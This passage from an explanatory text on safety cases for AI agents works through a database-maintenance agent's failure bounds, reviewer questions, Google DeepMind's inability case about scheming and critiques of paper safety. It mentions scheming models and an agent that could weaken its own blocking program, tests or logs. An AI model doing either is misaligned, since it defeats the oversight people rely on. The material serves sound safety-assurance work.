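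0.9925 × (1/4,800) + 0.0075 ≈ 0.0077

or about 1 in 130. It would also be about 1 in 130 without the two deductions, because the unknown ticket types dominate. The program divides the whole sum by 100, which gives about 1 in 13,000. Even if it let through one attempt in ten, the total would be about 1 in 1,300 and still within the limit.

The division by 100 assumes that the program works as well on the agent's attempts as on the 300 test attempts. This assumption is least certain for unfamiliar tickets, where the agent may issue unfamiliar commands. Ending the run after one blocked attempt also matters, because an agent that could try ten times would have almost a 10% chance of getting past a program that fails once in 100 attempts.

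If each of the three figures has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the testers can calculate each bound at 98.3% confidence, which replaces the 3 in the rule of three with about 4.1. The total then becomes about 1 in 9,000.

A reviewer should also object to the company's limit. With 15,600 tickets a year, 1 in 1,000 allows about 16 irreversible deletions, while in the earlier example the company's own developers caused three. ISO 21448 accepts several ways of justifying a limit, including a positive risk balance, which for vehicles means that the automated system must carry less risk than human drivers. By that standard, the limit should be below the developers' rate of 1 in 5,200. The agent meets this limit if the program fails once in 100 attempts, but not if it fails once in ten. The decision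 to release the agent therefore depends mainly on evidence of how often that program, a short piece of ordinary software, fails.

The safety case should also specify what would invalidate it. The company expects about 1,300 tickets in the first month, and the case allows for about ten of unknown types. If 20 turn up, the 0.75% figure is probably too low, and the company should recalculate the total before the agent continues. A single unauthorised deletion that gets past the program should stop the agent immediately.

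### What each kind of evidence can support

Coverage and the usage data behind it support the figure for the untested share in the sum. Coverage is also the natural evidence for the blocking program, because testers can combine command types, database settings and backup states in a covering array, and covering arrays suit ordinary code better than they suit a model. But coverage can't replace the failure bound for tested use.

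Clean runs provide that bound, but adding more of them can't reduce the untested share, because the simulated environment would still have the same gaps.

Falsification has no term of its own in the sum. A search that finds no faults helps answer recorded doubts about the kinds of fault it has been shown to detect. It can't justify a lower worst case for the payment tickets, because the searchers had no simulated payment firm either.

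The doubt about false notes that take effect late in a run also remains, because the company's search missed most of the planted faults of that kind. Longer simulated runs might reduce this doubt, but the blocking program protects the data even if the doubt is justified.

### Questions for a reviewer

Outside reviewers should list the hazards and the parts of the argument they consider weakest before comparing them with the developer's, as the external review of Google DeepMind's case recommends. Otherwise they tend to look where the developer has already looked. The following questions suit the maintenance agent and, with small changes, most other agents.

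| Question | Answer that should sink the claim |
|---|---|
| Which decision does the case support, and until when? | It doesn't specify a decision or an end date |
| What exactly did the testers run? | The model without the tools and permissions it will have in use |
| What counts as a failure? | "Serious harm", without a definition |
| Who set the limit, and when? | The testers, after they saw the results |
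| Where do the frequencies come from? | Nobody measured them |
| What share of use could no test reach? | Nobody estimated it, or it is said to be zero |
| What prevents damage in that share? | Only the agent's instructions |
| How many of the runs were on different tickets? | 30,000 runs on 300 tickets, counted as 30,000 tickets |
| How many planted failures did the judge and the search catch? | Nobody planted any |
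| Can the agent change the tests, the logs or the safeguards? | Yes, and nobody would notice |
| Which doubts remain, and who accepted them? | None remain |

Some of these answers defeat only part of a case. Without measured frequencies, the company can't state a failure rate, but it can still report which ticket types it tested. Not having a definition of failure is more serious, because all the results depend on that definition.

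The question about safeguards is easy to overlook. The maintenance agent edits code, and the blocking program is code in one of the company's repositories. If the agent is allowed to work on that repository, it could weaken the program that the whole argument depends on while handling a routine ticket. The company should keep that repository, the tests and the logs under an account the agent can't use.

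### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) found growing interest in safety cases among developers and governments, but little clarity about what they should look like. Researchers have since written templates, which are reusable outlines for a particular kind of system or risk. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a common type of argument, the inability argument, which is meant to show that the model can't cause the harm in question. This kind of argument wouldn't work for the maintenance agent, which can delete data.

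In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation to do so, so it was enough to show that Gemini lacked one. The evidence came from tests on simplified tasks.

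The external review took six people about a day a week for three months. The reviewers praised the argument's openness but found that it didn't define severe harm or specify whether the claim covered only the model or also its tools and memory. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant the AI laboratory or all of Google, which had about 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release.

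Two past accidents count against the premise about stealth, because neither required anyone to hide anything. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software deployment sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Privileged access to important systems and a failure of ordinary controls were enough to cause this damage, as they would be for the maintenance agent.

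The reviewers judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked these abilities on the tasks used, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in deployment. They added that behavioural tests alone can't provide enough assurance for a decision where severe harm is possible. In their view, the gaps reflect the state of the field rather than a fault specific to Google DeepMind.

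*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial that looked at the same case from a customer's side. The customer was an imagined robot manufacturer that wanted a coding agent to write software for its products. The manufacturer could make little use of Google DeepMind's case, because the claim depended on oversight inside Google, which a customer doesn't receive with the model. No case could be made for deploying the agent as first planned.

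The argument became feasible after the team added controls and widened the system under review to include the development process and the robots' surroundings. The team also narrowed the decision from whether to deploy to whether to invest in more controls and evidence. The maintenance company has a similar option, since approving a three-month pilot on databases with continuous backups requires a much weaker claim than approving a full release. The team's trial shows less about whether the controls would work, because the manufacturer was fictional and the team had little evidence about the controls.

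Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to supply each model with a description of its known failure modes and the conditions under which their safety claims hold, as suppliers of components for other safety-critical systems already do. The maintenance company could then check whether the developer's tests covered anything like its own tools and permissions.

In 2026, developers did not go as far as claiming that their evaluations were sufficient. OpenAI's caveat about clean results for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's "low" rating of misalignment risk, both described earlier, are reasonable, but a reader can't use either in the sum, which needs a failure bound and an untested share. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports from outside, which gives some protection against a developer judging itself too generously.

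### False assurance

Some critics think that safety cases can make systems less safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft was lost in Afghanistan. According to MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor and said it had created a "culture of paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson is probably the best-known critic. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises two of her objections. The first is confirmation bias, because authors look for evidence that supports a conclusion they have already reached. The second is after-the-fact assurance, which comes too late to influence the design. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* raises the first concern about AI too, since a developer might test for hacking ability with tasks that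 are unlikely to reveal it. The maintenance company could do something similar without being dishonest, by leaving out tickets that are hard to simulate and forgetting to count them in the untested share.

AI also makes paper safety easier to produce. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that AI-generated documents can look coherent even when nobody involved understands the system. They propose that the decision-maker should have to explain the case, predict what the system would do in new situations and say what they don't understand. They have designed tests for this but haven't yet tried them on anyone.

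Defenders of safety cases accept part of this criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but regard the risk of confirmation bias as credible. Leveson has also written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a bold statement. A comparison between industries is weak evidence because drilling for oil at sea may simply be more dangerous.

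*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* reports that experts disagree about how much safety cases will help with AI. Supporters value their flexibility compared with rigid rules, while sceptics expect them to have little influence on less responsible companies. A company that has already decided to release its agent can write a safety case to support that decision.

The two exercises above are modest evidence for the defenders. One exposed serious gaps in a published case, and the other ended with a narrower decision than it started with, so the method can produce unwelcome answers. But neither team had a product to sell. The external reviewers also wrote counter-cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that the original case fails. The maintenance company could pay a second team to argue that the agent will destroy data within six months, give it the same logs as the first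 team, and have someone with no stake in the release date read both arguments.
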